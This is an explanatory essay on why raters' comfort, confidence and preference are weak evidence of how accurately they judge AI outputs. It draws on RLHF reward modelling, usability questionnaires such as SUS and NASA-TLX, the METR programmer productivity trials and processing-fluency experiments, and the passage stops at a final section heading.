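# Why rater comfort and satisfaction are weak evidence of feedback quality

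## Feedback interfaces and the two ways of judging them

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems rely on people, called raters, to judge what the systems produce. Raters may be paid crowdworkers, experts or ordinary users. They work through a feedback interface, which consists of the screen, the question format and any aids, such as a summary written by another AI model. Companies use these judgments in training, so they have good reason to care whether the interface helps raters judge correctly.

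There are two ways to judge an interface. One is to test what raters do with it, most directly by giving them cases with a known right answer and counting how often they reach it. The other is to ask raters whether it was easy to use, whether they felt sure of their answers, and whether they prefer it to the old tool. Asking is quick and cheap, and developers often do it. But the replies are weak evidence about accuracy, partly because of how people experience mental effort and partly because the questions are about ease, confidence and preference.

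### What a rater does

In the most common version of the task, the rater sees a prompt and two answers side by side and picks the better one. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) breaks this work into steps. The rater reads the conversation so far, reads both answers in full, then goes back and forth between them looking for points to compare. Each difference shifts the rater's preference a little, and after weighing several, the rater submits one overall choice. With long or unfamiliar answers, a rater may skim, or forget what the first answer contained by the end of the second, and the submitted choice doesn't show whether this happened.

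Raters can also score each answer separately. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, evaluated each output alone and then ranked all the outputs for a prompt. OpenAI encouraged them to record ties. Scores can show that two answers are both wrong, which a comparison can't do because it records only their order.

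Some feedback interfaces now combine scoring, comparison and AI help. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) presents one that shows raters a search query, the candidate answers and some retrieved reference notes. To guide them, it also shows an analysis of the searcher's intent written by the model they are helping to train. Raters score each answer on points such as factual grounding and safety, then compare the answers side by side.

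Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a model that predicts which outputs people will approve. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard method. The reward model gives every answer a numerical score, and if *d* is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, then the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)).

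If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. A second round of training then pushes the language model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

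One of their examples comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The question was who the South African president is. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was right, so training raises the score of answers like it. If the rater had picked Zuma, the same training formula would have moved the scores in the opposite direction, because it has no term for whether the rater was correct. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about preference data in general. Labelers judge under time pressure and possible ambiguity, and they may reward a wrong answer for sounding confident, a mistake that training can then amplify.

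### Performance and rater reports

An invented example illustrates the difference between the two kinds of evidence. A developer has built two interfaces for raters to compare answers to factual questions. Plain shows the question and both answers in full. Summary adds a short AI-written summary above each answer. Forty raters try both, judging 20 pairs of answers with each. Afterwards, 32 of the 40 say they prefer Summary. The developer also knows which answer in each pair is correct, and raters chose it 78% of the time with Plain and 70% with Summary.

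The 78% and 70% are measures of performance, specifically accuracy, which is the share of judgments that match the correct answer. To estimate accuracy, a developer needs reference answers from a source other than the interface under test. If the developer had taken the answers from the AI-written summaries, Summary would have been guaranteed to win. For questions of taste, it is less clear what the reference answer could be, so researchers often use other raters' choices.

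Reliability, another measure of performance, is whether judgments repeat across raters or occasions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was so low on pairs where one answer had seemed only "slightly better" that the researchers excluded those pairs when testing models. Unreliable judgments cannot all be accurate, since a rater who switches sides on a factual question must have been wrong once. But raters can also agree and all be wrong, as might happen if the summaries in the invented example left out the same crucial detail for everyone.

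Time per judgment is the easiest of these measures to log. A developer can sometimes also learn about raters from their choices alone. Companies cannot supervise ordinary users as they would hired staff, so *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Attentive users should favor the stronger model more often than careless ones, who may choose more or less at random.

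The other way to judge an interface is to ask raters how easy the task felt, how much work it was, how confident they are in a judgment, how satisfied they are with the interface, and which of two tools they would rather use. Shi and colleagues collected both kinds of evidence when they tested DxHF, an interface that breaks each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and draws links between similar ones. The 160 participants used both DxHF and an ordinary side-by-side screen, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on each comparison, and left comments at the end. Their accuracy, measured as agreement with preference labels that Anthropic had collected earlier, was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% without it. They also took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. The comments were mostly favorable, though some people found the claims clarifying and others found them distracting. One participant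 wrote that DxHF made comparison "easier and faster". That person may have been faster with DxHF, unlike the average participant, but it is just as possible that the work only felt faster.

### Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction

Usability researchers had terms for this long before chatbots. The second edition of ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), divides usability into three aspects. Effectiveness is the "accuracy and completeness with which users achieve specified goals". Efficiency is the "resources used in relation to the results achieved", such as time or effort. Satisfaction is the extent to which a person's physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet that person's needs and expectations.

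Effectiveness depends on the goal, which for a feedback interface is a correct judgment. Effectiveness therefore largely means accuracy, efficiency means time and effort per judgment, and satisfaction means what raters report. By these definitions, the developer's survey measured only satisfaction. ISO warns that usability is broader than ease of use, and notes that users may be unaware of their own errors. Unnoticed errors matter more in rating than in most office work. Someone who fails to print a letter can see that it didn't print, but a rater who picks the wrong answer usually gets no sign of the mistake and so won't complain about it in a survey.

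### The System Usability Scale and NASA-TLX

Studies of interfaces often use two questionnaires. One is the System Usability Scale (SUS), which dates from 1986 and has ten statements that people mark from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The HRI Scale Database's *System Usability Scale (SUS)* (2025) gives the wording. Half the statements are favorable, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", and half are unfavorable, such as "I found the system very cumbersome to use". Other statements concern complexity, consistency, how quickly people would learn the system and whether they would need technical help. The statement most closely related to the quality of the work is "I felt very confident using the system", but a rater can agree with it after getting every judgment wrong.

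To score the questionnaire, a researcher subtracts 1 from the mark on each favorable statement, subtracts the mark on each unfavorable statement from 5, adds up the ten results and multiplies by 2.5. Suppose one of the forty raters marks 4 on every favorable statement about Summary and 2 on every unfavorable one. Each statement contributes 3 points, the sum is 30, and the SUS score is 75 out of 100. The scale's author, John Brooke, explains in *SUS*, a retrospective from 2013, that his team stretched the scale to 100 because managers would find it easier to grasp, and that the score is not a percentage. An average system scores about 68.

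Brooke says he designed the SUS for office software, where users' opinions affected sales and support costs. In his earlier research on systems that helped doctors and plant operators make decisions, opinions had hardly mattered. What mattered most was whether people reached the right conclusion with little effort and few mistakes. Rating AI outputs seems much more like the doctors' case. Brooke also picked the scale's ten statements without measuring anyone's performance. Twenty colleagues rated two programs, one very easy to use and one nearly impossible, on 50 candidate statements, and he chose ten that correlated strongly with one another. Later work found that people who had seen a system for only five or six seconds, too little time to judge a single pair of long answers, gave it SUS scores much like those they gave after extended use. Scores after about ten minutes differed, for reasons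 that remain unclear.

The second questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, measures how much work a task felt like. People have used it in cockpits and control rooms since the 1980s. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. In the procedure in NASA's manual, people mark each scale on a line with 20 equal intervals, and the software converts each mark to a number from 0 to 100. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, they also say which contributed more to the workload. The number of times a person picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15.

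Here is how that might go for the same rater and the Summary interface:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Effort | 35 | 4 | 140 |
| Performance (0 = good, 100 = poor) | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Time pressure | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 445, and dividing by 15 gives a workload of about 30. Many researchers skip the weights and average the six ratings, which here gives 22.5. The choice can affect the score substantially. When Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025), in *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, gave the full version to seven people, the ratings averaged about 52 without weights and 65 with them.

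The performance scale is the one most likely to mislead a developer who sees it in a table of results, because it records how successful people think they were and how satisfied they are with that, not how well they did. The rater above marked 10, close to "good", and the mark would still be 10 if that rater had got six of the 20 pairs wrong without noticing. The scale also runs from good to poor, while the other five run from low to high. NASA acknowledges in its instructions that this order has confused some people, and Pahr and Di Bartolomeo suspect that the same confusion caused the widely scattered answers in their survey.

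### Three claims that sound alike

People who say that satisfaction "goes with" accuracy may mean any of three things: that satisfied raters are more accurate than dissatisfied ones, that a given rater is more accurate on items that felt easy than on items that felt hard, or that the interface raters prefer yields more accurate judgments. These claims are about raters, items and interfaces respectively, and none implies either of the others.

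The invented trial shows how they come apart. Suppose the developer splits the results further:

| | Plain | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who prefer it | 8 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Accuracy, all judgments | 78% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the more satisfied half of raters | 82% | 74% |
| Accuracy of the less satisfied half | 74% | 66% |
| Share of judgments that felt easy | 40% | 80% |
| Accuracy when the judgment felt easy | 90% | 72.5% |
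| Accuracy when it felt hard | 70% | 60% |

The claim about raters is true here. Under both interfaces, the more satisfied half of raters did eight points better, perhaps because people who know the subject find the task more pleasant and also make fewer mistakes. The claim about items is also true, since judgments that felt easy were right more often than judgments that felt hard under both interfaces. The claim about interfaces is false, because accuracy was eight points lower with the interface that most people preferred. The summaries made twice as many judgments feel easy, including many where the decisive error was in a detail that the summary had dropped. As a result, ease was still a sign of accuracy under Summary, but a weaker one than under Plain.

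A developer choosing between Plain and Summary needs evidence for the claim about interfaces, and even strong evidence for the other two claims does not establish it. Published correlations are easy to misread on this point. Hornbæk and Law pointed out in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (2007) that researchers can compute a correlation across single tasks, across each person's averages for an interface, or across the averages of whole interfaces. They used the most detailed level their data allowed, which for satisfaction was often each person's average for an interface, and found a correlation of only 0.164 between effectiveness and satisfaction. Such a correlation can mix differences between people with differences between interfaces.

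Direct evidence on interfaces is harder to get, because a trial of two interfaces yields only one comparison, however many raters take part. Shi and colleagues ran a small trial with three versions of their tool, and the versions ranked in the same order on rated usefulness and on accuracy. The full version scored highest on both usefulness (4.31, against 3.94 and 3.81 for two cut-down versions) and accuracy (66.7%, against 65.7% and 63%). But each version was used for only 108 judgments, three from each of 36 people, so the gap in accuracy between the top two amounts to one judgment. Two rankings of three versions would also match by chance one time in six.

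## How often satisfaction and performance agree in usability studies

Usability researchers have pooled results from dozens of studies to test whether people usually do best with the interface they like best, a question that a single trial with three versions of a tool can't settle. People tend to like what works for them, but the tendency is weak in some collections of studies and fairly strong in others. Many of the studies measured how fast people worked or whether they finished a task, which is different from whether they judged something correctly.

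### Early comparisons

*Measuring usability* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994) reviewed 57 studies that reported both how well people performed with computer systems and which systems they preferred. According to Hornbæk and Law, users preferred the system they performed better with in about three-quarters of cases. If preference were unrelated to performance, the two would still match half the time when users compared two systems, so 75% is midway between chance and perfect agreement.

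Nielsen and Levy counted agreements because the original papers rarely gave enough statistics for a finer analysis. A count gives the same weight to a system that saves a few seconds as to one that saves an hour. Their conclusion was fairly favorable to asking users. In the mailing-list post *Usability Must Die*, Pittas (2002) quotes them as writing that a developer who goes by opinions alone has "a reasonably large chance of success". They also urged caution, because users often preferred systems that were "measurably worse for them".

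A larger comparison in 2012 by Nielsen's consultancy, the Nielsen Norman Group, plotted performance against satisfaction for 298 websites, applications and intranets, according to the user-research firm Research Collective. The correlation was again positive, though in a fair number of cases people performed poorly with designs they liked or well with designs they disliked. But the plot combines designs meant for different tasks. An intranet for filing taxes might score low on both measures because taxes are hard and unpleasant. That would strengthen the correlation without showing that users can pick the better of two tax forms.

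Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk were more skeptical in *Measuring usability: are effectiveness, efficiency, and satisfaction really correlated?* (2000). In their experiment, 87 people solved 20 information-retrieval tasks about programming problems, and the time they took had almost no correlation with the quality of their solutions. The researchers also reviewed papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and recommended that usability tests measure effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction separately. Their experiment is better evidence about people and their attempts at tasks than about interfaces, since one experiment offers few interfaces to compare. Its result on speed and quality is still a useful warning against treating quick ratings as a sign of good ones.

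### Correlations from the raw data

Hornbæk and Law tried to resolve the disagreement by going back to the original measurements. They asked the researchers behind 386 studies, published from 2003 to 2005, for their data and got usable files for 73. The correlation of 0.164 comes from the 39 of these that measured both effectiveness and satisfaction. It was small overall but positive in 86% of the studies.

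People also made fewer errors with the interfaces they preferred, about 13% compared with 18% for the others. That difference would matter to a company collecting ratings, but it is based on each person's own favorite, and a developer usually has to pick one interface for everybody. Suppose half of the raters prefer Plain and make fewer errors with it, while the other half prefer Summary and make fewer errors with that. Error rates will be lower on preferred interfaces even if Plain and Summary are equally good on average. The developer would then do better to let each rater choose an interface than to pick one for everybody by vote.

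Six of the studies asked people how well they thought they had done, for example how good their answers were. Such questions are closer to asking a rater about confidence than questions about liking are. The correlation between people's self-assessments and their measured effectiveness averaged 0.22, which Hornbæk and Law could not distinguish from zero. It ranged from −0.23 in one study to 0.80 in another, so people could judge their own performance in some settings but had little idea in others. Six studies are too few to say what made the difference. Experience may be one factor, since Kissel (1995), in *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, found that the match between ratings and performance depended partly on how much people had used computers.

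### Stronger correlations in industrial tests

The best evidence for trusting satisfaction comes from companies' own usability tests, which they rarely publish. *Correlations among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (Sauro and Lewis, 2009) covers 90 such tests, with 2,286 users and 1,034 tasks, on products including printers, accounting software and websites. When testers asked about satisfaction right after each task, it correlated at 0.51 with completing the task, −0.47 with time and −0.44 with errors. When they asked once at the end of the test, the correlations were weaker, at 0.24, −0.25 and −0.16.

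Part of the reason for the high figures is the level of aggregation, meaning what each data point in the correlation stands for. Sauro and Lewis calculated the same correlations in several ways. For satisfaction after each task and task completion, the averages across tests were:

| What the correlation compares | Correlation | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Different users attempting the same task | 0.42 | Raters |
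| Users' averages over all their tasks | 0.42 | Raters |
| One user's attempts at different tasks | 0.63 | Items |
| Tasks' averages over all users | 0.68 | Items |

Satisfaction and performance correlated more strongly across tasks than across people. One likely reason is that people use rating scales differently. For the same experience, a generous person may give a 6 and a stricter one a 4. This adds noise to comparisons between people, but not to comparisons within one person's ratings. Averaging each task's ratings over all its users removes still more of this noise, leaving largely the difference between easy and hard tasks.

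None of these rows tests the claim about interfaces. In all but four of the 90 tests, every participant used the same product. A high correlation in such a test means satisfaction was a good guide to which users did well with that product, or which tasks went well. It can't show whether people would have liked a better product more.

Correlating satisfaction with performance within each user's attempts also leaves some people out. Sauro and Lewis print a sample data set in which eight people attempt four tasks. One person failed the last task but rated it 4 out of 7, the same as the three tasks they completed. A correlation is undefined when one measure never varies, so this person is left out, even though their satisfaction ratings clearly failed to reflect the failed task.

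### When testers ask, and whether users notice a failure

Ratings given at the end of a test correlated less with task completion than ratings given after each task (0.24 versus 0.42). Both correlations used users' averages as the data points, so aggregation does not explain the gap. Some of it arises because different tests asked at different times. Among 325 people for whom Sauro and Lewis had both kinds of rating, the gap was smaller (0.35 versus 0.43). They suspect that a question about a whole product brings in people's past use of it, their opinion of the brand or their experience with customer support. A rating given right after a task probably depends more on the task.

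Hornbæk and Law's data mostly had satisfaction ratings for a whole interface. The correlation between satisfaction and errors was about 0.20 in magnitude in their data, and 0.16 in the industrial tests when testers asked about satisfaction at the end. The two papers therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest, and a developer who surveys raters once at the end of a trial should expect a correlation near these lower figures.

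The kind of task matters too. Typical tasks in the industrial tests were submitting an expense report or putting paper in a printer. Hornbæk and Law's studies were more varied and included writing essays and editing code. Hornbæk and Law distinguished errors made along the way, such as clicking the wrong menu, from errors in the finished work, such as a new bug in the code. Errors along the way correlated with efficiency at 0.441, compared with 0.155 for errors in the finished work. This is partly because a wrong click takes time to undo, but users also notice wrong clicks and can be annoyed by them. Sauro and Lewis observe that errors along the way are much more common in standard usability tests, and that users may be unaware of errors in the finished work, which would weaken any correlation with satisfaction.

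In *Do Users Fail A Task And Still Rate It As Easy?*, Sauro later used an enlarged version of the same database, with 19,576 task attempts, to check how often people fail without lowering their ratings. About 29% of the attempts failed, and users gave 14% of the failures the highest rating. They gave it to 27% of the successes, only about twice as often. The highest rating was still somewhat informative, since about 83% of the attempts that received it had succeeded, compared with 71% of all attempts. The lowest rating was more informative, since only 22% of the attempts that received it had succeeded.

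Sauro thinks one major reason users give high ratings after failing a task is that they don't know they failed. This is worrying for feedback interfaces, because a rater who prefers the wrong one of two answers has made an error in the finished work and usually never learns the outcome. Correlations from tasks where people can see the failure, such as a jammed printer, therefore probably overstate how closely satisfaction tracks performance in rating work.

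### What the correlations mean for two people

It is hard to say whether 0.164 is a lot or a little, so it helps to turn it into a probability. Suppose that satisfaction and effectiveness follow a bivariate normal distribution, which means roughly that each follows a bell curve and that plotting one against the other gives an oval cloud. Pick two people at random. The chance that the more satisfied of them is also the more effective is

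1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π,

where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

To see why, let *S* be the difference between the two people in satisfaction and *E* the difference in effectiveness, both scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Then *E* = *rS* + √(1 − *r*²)*Z*, where *Z* is random noise unrelated to *S*. A plot of *S* against *Z* is a round cloud, so all directions from its center are equally likely. *S* is positive in half the directions, and so is *E*. If *r* is zero, these two half circles overlap by a quarter circle, or π/2 radians. A positive correlation turns them toward each other and widens the overlap by arcsin(*r*). The region where both differences are negative is the same size. Adding the two regions and dividing by 2π, the full circle, gives the formula.

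| Measures compared | Size of correlation | Chance that they agree on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| No relationship | 0 | 50% |
| Satisfaction and effectiveness (Hornbæk and Law) | 0.164 | 55% |
| People's own assessment and effectiveness (Hornbæk and Law) | 0.22 | 57% |
| Satisfaction at the end and completion (Sauro and Lewis) | 0.24 | 58% |
| Preference and performance (Nielsen and Levy) | 0.44 | 65% |
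| Satisfaction after each task and completion (Sauro and Lewis) | 0.51 | 67% |

With a correlation of 0.164, the more satisfied of two people is also the more effective 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even at 0.51, choosing by satisfaction gives the wrong answer for a third of pairs. The rows don't all compare people, however. The 0.51 is an average over several levels of aggregation, so the pairs may be of people, tasks or single attempts.

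The percentages are approximations, because error counts and completion rates seldom follow a bell curve. For example, Nielsen and Levy counted about 75% agreement in their review, but the correlation of 0.44 that Sauro reports from their work corresponds to 65% under this model. The 55% also doesn't apply to a choice between Plain and Summary, because Hornbæk and Law's figure isn't a correlation between interfaces.

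### Metro maps

Some experiments test directly whether satisfaction and performance agree, by having people use competing designs for the same task. *Preference versus performance* (Roberts, Gray and Lesnik, 2017) compared two maps of the Paris Metro. One was octolinear, like most metro maps, with lines that run only horizontally, vertically or at 45 degrees, and the other was drawn with smooth curves. People planned journeys faster with the curved map, but which map they preferred was unrelated to how fast they had been.

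In another experiment, people rated nine versions of the London Underground map for usability and attractiveness, and clearly favored the octolinear designs. Some seemed to believe that a good map needs simple lines, and others that it needs octolinear lines. Roberts and colleagues then tested three maps of the Berlin network. Planning times did not differ, but people still rated the maps' usability differently after using them.

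The researchers conclude that the ratings reflect expectations about what a good map looks like. If so, using a design doesn't necessarily correct people's opinion of it. The journey planners had just used the Berlin maps, but small differences in planning time are hard to notice, whereas anyone can see whether a map looks like a typical metro map. Raters may similarly favor a feedback interface because it looks modern or resembles a tool they know. These experiments again measured speed, so they don't show whether preference would have predicted wrong turns any better.

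### Felt and measured speed with AI tools

In a more recent trial, programmers were wrong about whether AI tools sped them up or slowed them down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which was run at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then decided at random whether to allow AI for it. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when the researchers allowed AI.

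The programmers had a good sense of which tasks would take longer. Their predictions for individual tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI, and 0.59 when they could not. But they were wrong about which way of working was faster. In the terms used for Plain and Summary, their impressions were informative about items but wrong about the interface.

Even the measured times came from the programmers, who reported how long they had spent on each task. The researchers also collected screen recordings, and when they analyzed how people spent their time, they dropped recordings that differed from the reported time by more than 20%. Programmers needed only a decent memory or a clock to report the time spent on a task they had just finished, but to say how much time AI had saved, they had to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken without it, which nobody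 in the trial observed. A rater who judges each pair of answers once, on one screen, would have the same difficulty saying which screen made the judgments better.

After the trial, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them had worked with. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference, and the researchers could not tell whether people were trading speed for ease. Preferring an easier tool may be reasonable, but that preference is not evidence of speed, or of accuracy, which the trial was not designed to measure.

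The trial is weak evidence of how useful AI coding tools are now. It was small, and it tested early-2025 tools on large, mature projects that the programmers had worked on for an average of five years. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports on a second experiment with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the original trial, and an estimated 4% less for the new recruits. The confidence intervals for both groups included a slowdown.

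METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The missing tasks were likely those where they expected AI to help most, so people's preference for the tool made its effect harder to measure. A developer who lets raters skip an interface they dislike could have the same problem.

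Reports of faster work have continued to grow. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent felt three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed. They may also have overcorrected for that gap or done different kinds of work. The only study METR knew of that had compared survey answers with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure was its own 2025 trial.

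Newer models can produce large measured gains over older ones. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. The researchers randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older model Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. So programmers who feel faster today may well be right. But the pilot didn't include anyone working without AI, so it doesn't test the threefold speed-up that people reported in the survey.

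## How mental ease becomes confidence

The programmers who wrongly believed that AI had saved them time may have judged partly by how easy the work felt. Psychologists use the term processing fluency for how easy it feels to take in, recall or think about something. People use this feeling to judge whether a statement is true, whether they have understood a text and whether they got an answer right. This works well when easy things tend to be right, but it also means that clear print or smooth prose can make a rater more confident without improving the judgment.

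### From ease to a judgment

Fort and Shulman (2024), in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, give the example of students leaving an exam. Those who found it easy assume they did well, and those who found it hard expect a poor mark. They are right often enough to keep relying on how easy the exam felt, though the mark sometimes surprises them.

A rater checking an AI system's answer about a drug's side effects may find it easy to read. The ease may come from the answer's short, plain sentences, the screen, or a similar answer the rater read an hour earlier. The rater may notice it only as a vague sense that the work is going well, and usually attributes it to a cause without stopping to think. If the rater attributes it to good writing, it need not affect the judgment. But the rater may instead conclude that the answer is correct, or that they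 must know the subject well. Psychologists call rules of thumb like "easy to read, so probably true" naive theories.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested that rule by varying the color of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. The students called the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones significantly more often. Reber and Schwarz conclude that anything that makes a statement feel easier to process is likely to make it seem truer.

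A tendency to say "true" doesn't necessarily make someone less accurate, because they will accept more false statements but also more true ones, and the two effects can cancel out. When a rater compares two answers side by side, the tendency shouldn't affect the choice if it favors both equally. The danger is greater when one answer is easier to read, because the tendency then favors that answer whether or not it is correct.

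### When ease is a good clue

Whether ease can be trusted depends on its ecological validity, which is how closely ease and correctness go together in the setting where someone is judging. They can go together closely. In *The Impact of Item Difficulty on Judgment of Confidence*, Zhou and Jia (2023) gave 37 students 36 puzzles about finding the missing piece of a pattern, and asked after each how likely their answer was to be right. Students took longer on harder puzzles and were less sure of their answers, and solving time accounted for 43.8% of the effect of difficulty on confidence.

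The students' confidence was also a good guide to which answers were right. Zhou and Jia measured this with gamma, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1, and found an average of 0.73. This means that when a student got one puzzle right and another wrong, and was more confident about one of the two answers, that answer was the right one roughly 87% of the time. Ease was informative here because it came from solving the puzzle, and a student who quickly sees how a pattern works has usually understood it.

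Unkelbach argued in *Reversing the Truth Effect* that people learn from experience to associate mental ease with truth. Consistent with this, people became less inclined to believe easily processed statements after a training phase in which such statements tended to be false. In another experiment, the training used color contrast to vary ease, and the effect carried over to statements that were easy to process because people had seen them before. However, Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) found in *The differential effects of fluency* that people had more trouble learning to associate ease with falsehood when the ease came from repetition than when it came from color. That could matter for raters who see the same claims in answer after answer.

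An invented example shows how a change of setting can spoil a good clue. Suppose that half of the answers a rater sees are correct, that a share *a* of the correct answers are easy to read, and that a share *b* of the incorrect ones are. The chance that an easy-to-read answer is correct is then

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose half of an AI system's answers are correct, and that 60% of the correct answers and 30% of the incorrect ones are easy to read. An easy answer then has a 67% chance of being correct, so the rater does well to take ease into account. Now the developer adds a tool that rewrites answers in smoother prose, so that 90% of both kinds are easy to read. The chance falls to 50%, and ease no longer helps the rater tell correct answers from incorrect ones. But twice as many answers now feel easy, and a rater who still treats ease as a sign of correctness will be too confident about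 all of them. AI systems can cause the same problem without a rewriting tool, since they can state an error as smoothly as a fact, and some training may make their errors more convincing.

### Font size and memory

Memory experiments test these ideas well because researchers can compare what people expect to remember with what they do remember minutes later. Rhodes and Castel (2008), in *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information*, showed students words in large (48-point) or small (18-point) print. After each word, the students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they would recall it later. They were more confident about the large words in every version of the experiment below, but print size made no significant difference to how many words they recalled.

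| Version | Students | Prediction, large print | Prediction, small print | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single list of words | 20 | 60.8 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Two lists, with a test after each | 28 | 42.7 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| Pairs of words, half of them related | 28 | 52.0 | 48.6 | 3.5 |
| Warning that size does not matter | 54 | 48.0 | 44.4 | 3.6 |
| Ratings of forgetting, converted | 18 | 58.8 | 44.8 | 14.0 |

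In the version with pairs, students based their predictions mainly on whether the pairs were related, which was a better clue than print size. They predicted 75% recall for related pairs and 26% for unrelated ones, and recalled 86% and 28%. Print size still had a small effect on their predictions. Taking one test did not correct the error, which was about as large on the second list as on the first. A warning reduced it from 0.85 standard deviations in the original version to 0.20.

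After the version with the warning, Rhodes and Castel asked the students whether print size had influenced their predictions. Only 17 of the 54 said it had. The other 37 students' predictions averaged 48.2 for the large words and 44.9 for the small ones, a gap nearly as wide as among the 17. If a developer asks raters whether the layout affected their judgments, they may also sincerely but wrongly say no.

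In a sixth version, some words alternated between capital and lowercase letters, as in "PiAnO", which makes reading hard at any size. Print size did not affect predictions for these words. Rhodes and Castel take this as evidence that large print had raised predictions by making words easier to read.

That is probably only part of the explanation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically*, measured how quickly 28 students could recognize words in large and small print. Print size had a large effect on the students' predictions of their recall (1.10 standard deviations) and again had no effect on recall itself, but recognition speed accounted for only about 6% of the effect on predictions. The 6% figure may be an underestimate, because the students recognized the words in one task and made their predictions in another.

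Beliefs about memory also affected predictions. When Wang and colleagues told students that easy-to-read words are easier to remember, the students predicted they would recall 57% of words in large print and 47% of words in small print. Students who were told that hard-to-read words are easier to remember predicted about 56% for both. But even people who believed that neither ease nor size affects memory predicted slightly higher recall for large print, 48% against 44%. So people seem both to reason about ease and to respond to it directly, which may be why a warning helps but doesn't fully work.

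### Effort in the classroom

The font experiments concern single words, while a developer wants to know about whole ways of working. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) offers a closer parallel, comparing two ways of teaching introductory physics at university. The researchers randomly assigned students to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors, with the same content and handouts. Students in the active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. The researchers think the students took the extra mental effort as a sign of poor learning. They warn that a university that judged teaching by students' impressions could promote the worse method. A developer who surveys raters might likewise choose the worse interface.

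*Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a similar pattern in ordinary courses, where 67.5% of students in those with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based ones. Because these were existing courses, other differences between them could explain some of the gap.

Effort doesn't always make students feel they are learning less. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, had 146 medical students attend one lecture and one interactive session, in which teams discussed the kind of cases the lecturer would otherwise have talked through. After the interactive session, students scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test, and their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations higher. They already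 had some experience of learning in teams and discussed each question for only a minute or two, so the sessions may not have felt very strenuous.

Even in this trial, students' feeling of learning was a poor guide to who had benefited. Among students with above-average grades, the interactive session raised test scores by only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, but it raised their feeling of learning by 0.48. Most of the gain in test scores went to students with lower grades. The feeling score also included enjoyment and opinions of the instructor, which may rise for reasons other than learning. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016), a smaller study of 39 students, found that an activity-based workshop was associated with more knowledge and confidence but not with more satisfaction.

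### Longer explanations from AI

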